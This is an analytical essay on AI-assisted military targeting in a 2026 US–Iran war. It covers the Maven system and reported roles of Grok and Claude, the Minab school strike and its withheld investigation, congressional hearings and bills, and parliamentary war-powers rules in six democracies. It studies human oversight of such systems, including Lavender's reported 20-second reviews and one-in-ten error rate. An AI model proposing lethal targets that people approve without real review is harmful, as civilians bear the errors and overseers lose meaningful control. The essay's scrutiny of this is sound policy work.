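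Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress the fullest official account in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) for a House hearing on 14 May. He credited the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. He wrote that Maven had more than 50,000 users, a fourfold increase. He described the time saved in targeting as "days into seconds" and, elsewhere, the time saved in synchronising targeting as weeks into hours, but he defined neither measure. He did not mention civilian casualties or give an error rate.

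Stanley also made a sworn declaration in June, in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that he said Maven had enabled US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* adds that he praised the efficiency gained from a government version of xAI's model Grok. The declaration is strong evidence that Grok worked inside Maven, but it is weak evidence of how much Grok mattered, because the government was defending xAI's power supply and so had a reason to stress the model's importance.

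The evidence for Claude's role comes from press reports. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the military had used Claude with Maven to plan strikes on Iran, even though Trump had ordered agencies the day before the war began to stop using Anthropic's products. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. "Suggested" could mean that the model found new targets or ranked a list analysts had already prepared. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) attributes to senior officials the narrower claim that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

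A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 officers sharing the work around the clock would have had over an hour for each, so the pace alone does not prove that people approved targets without looking. The military has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how often they rejected one. Those figures would show much more about human control than Cooper's assurance does. Maven's accuracy in the war is also unknown. Just Security reports that in early tests the system identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. The software has changed since then.

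For war powers, the speed of AI targeting may matter more than its accuracy. The 1973 law sets its deadline in days and assumes that Congress can catch up within 60. Congress took about 96 hours, the period in Stanley's declaration, to hold its first vote on Iran. A military that can strike ten times as many targets a day, the increase Just Security cites from press reports, can do far more before the deadline than Congress imagined in 1973.

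### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182, the figure Iranian state media gave.

The Pentagon has published no findings on the cause. By early July, four months after the strike, the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor released the results of its investigation, according to AP (2026). What the public knows about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials and other sources, and their accounts have shifted:

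- In March a US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause.
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who rejected the early speculation that AI had chosen the school.
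- The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share data, according to The Decoder.
- In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review that listed outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI among the causes, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, recounts.

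These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Even if AI did not pick the school, the staff may have trusted the software to do checks that people used to do. The cause of the error affects what a legislature should fix. Better testing would help if a model had mistaken a school for a barracks, but if an old database entry passed through a fast process with too few people to question it, the remedy is more staff and more current data.

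Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues for the second view. Her *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military made such mistakes without Maven, so AI is not necessary for a disaster of this kind. Her examples do not rule out that AI makes a difference, however, because software that speeds up targeting also leaves less time to notice an old error.

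The military and some members of Congress have drawn opposite lessons from the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A bipartisan bill from July would instead require commanders, for five years, to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would guard against targets that a model makes up, but it might not have saved the school, because an outdated intelligence file is also a non-AI source. Software that compared the file with recent satellite images might have detected that it was out of date.

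Congress has had little success in getting the report, which Democrats could not subpoena because they were in the minority. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask about the use of AI in the strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate the school's destruction as a war crime. Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Egypt Independent reported that investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further study. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report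 Until After the Midterms*).

### What the hearings asked about AI

In the first days of the war, Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress did not have enough detail to know whether a person approved every strike. "My plate is full already," he said. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the same committee, was sure that a human was always in the loop. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings. Senator Mark Kelly raised the lack of a legal framework with defence officials at a hearing that week.

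The next chances came at hearings on much wider subjects. On 30 April Hegseth appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee to argue for a $1.5 trillion defence budget. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that he listed "targeting cycles" among the uses of AI and said the Pentagon had put AI at the forefront. Stanley's hearing on 14 May covered science, technology and innovation across the department. He wrote in his statement that the question about AI-enabled warfare was "not whether it works, but rather how it can be scaled". A committee should ask for test results when it hears a claim like that, and the Minab investigators had already sent their findings to Central Command by then.

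The hearing on the subject took place on 16 September before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of House members that cannot write legislation. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time to intervene. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two other research or policy organisations and a university. None came from the Pentagon, so members could not ask how long officers in the Iran campaign had spent on each target.

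The bills that senators introduced in May and June are more precise than the hearings were. Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow AI in the use of force only if its error rate were no higher than that of trained people. Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic number of civilians present. Just Security, which compared the bills, notes that none fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time and information an operator needs to exercise it. The record-keeping rules in the Senate's defence bill would at least let a committee establish afterwards how much time and information an operator had. On 2 November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions about AI targeting for members to ask the Pentagon.

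### Who decides in other democracies

In the summer of 2022, DCAF and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly asked the Assembly's delegations how their parliaments control operations abroad. *Parliamentary Oversight of International Operations* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) reports the results. It distinguishes parliaments that can veto a deployment in advance from those that the government only has to notify or consult, and it finds no common standard. The table applies that distinction to six countries, based on their constitutions, laws and practice.

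| Country | Parliament's part | What the rules cover about the means |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Veto: a vote before any armed deployment, under a Constitutional Court ruling of 1994 and an act of 2005 | Troop numbers and the forces' capabilities |
| Netherlands | Notification in advance, normally with a debate, under Article 100 of the constitution | Units and rules of engagement, in a framework for the government's letter |
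| France | Notification within three days, and a vote if the operation lasts more than four months | Nothing specific |
| United Kingdom | Consultation by unwritten convention, with no legal duty | Nothing specific |
| United States | A vote required after 60 days, if the president accepts that there are hostilities | Nothing specific |
| Israel | Notification as soon as possible after the government or its security cabinet decides | Nothing specific |

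The British convention grew out of the Commons vote of March 2003 in favour of invading Iraq. In August 2013 members voted against striking Syria, by 285 to 272, and the government did not go ahead. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where the Commons had not yet approved military action. The government justified the strike as self-defence and told Parliament about it seventeen days later. In April 2018 Theresa May's government joined strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without a vote, and members debated them two days later.

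A parliament can debate a mission before deployment and still learn little about its targets, as the Dutch parliament did. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. Parliament had debated the mission but learned of the Dutch role in these deaths only in 2019, from journalists. A committee of inquiry reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on its coalition partners for target intelligence. If an ally's AI system had proposed the factory, members of parliament would have known even less about why the pilots attacked it.

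Israel has the weakest vote in the table and is the subject of the best-known reports of AI targeting. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the Gaza war. The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2026) has since documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. An analyst interviewed by Responsible Statecraft urged policymakers to press Israel on what its human review involves.

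The Knesset, Israel's parliament, seems never to have held a public hearing on Lavender. Its foreign affairs and defence committee does most of its work in closed session, and its intelligence subcommittee works in secret, so members may have questioned the army without the public knowing. That would give parliament some control over the system. But the officers' account and the army's denial disagree on facts an inquiry could check, such as the time spent on each target, and voters have no parliamentary finding to help them decide which is right.

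### Does a mandate cover software that arrives later?

The clearest answer comes from the United States, where Congress authorised the president in September 2001 to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the 11 September attacks. American forces made their first armed drone strike within weeks. Later administrations applied the same law to Islamic State. According to Just Security, the military used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The 2001 authorisation thus covered the use of an AI system whose development began in 2017, and no new vote in Congress was needed.

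German law comes closest to covering how force is used. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. "Capabilities" could include AI targeting, but requests describe them in broad categories such as reconnaissance or command support. New software that proposes targets would probably fall within one of these categories, so the government would not need a new vote. The Bundestag can only accept or reject the request as a whole, but it can later recall the troops. Most mandates run for about a year, so members also have a regular occasion to ask what has changed.

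A 2008 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court may matter for AI systems that only support an attack. In 2003, German soldiers helped crew NATO's AWACS surveillance aircraft over Turkey. The aircraft carried no weapons, but the court held that the Bundestag should have voted on the deployment because the crews were likely to become involved in the Iraq war. By the same logic, German soldiers who ran a targeting system for an ally at war might need the Bundestag's consent, even if they worked at a headquarters far from the fighting. The ruling applies only when German soldiers are involved, so an ally's use of German-made software would need no vote.

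When a legislature authorises the use of force, it can also limit the means the military may use. In September 2013 the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a draft authorisation for strikes on Syria that would have barred ground troops from combat and expired after 60 days, with one possible extension. The full Senate never voted on it. An authorisation today could require the government to tell a committee before it first uses software that proposes people or buildings as targets, and to report how many proposals officers reviewed and rejected.

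Governments would object on grounds of secrecy and speed, as the German ministry would to votes on drone updates, and a classified notice that causes no delay would again avoid most of these objections. The harder problem is that such a condition binds only a government that asks for a mandate, and in 2026 the American government did not seek one for either war. Rules on targeting software in a permanent statute, such as the defence act, would apply whether or not Congress had voted on the operation.
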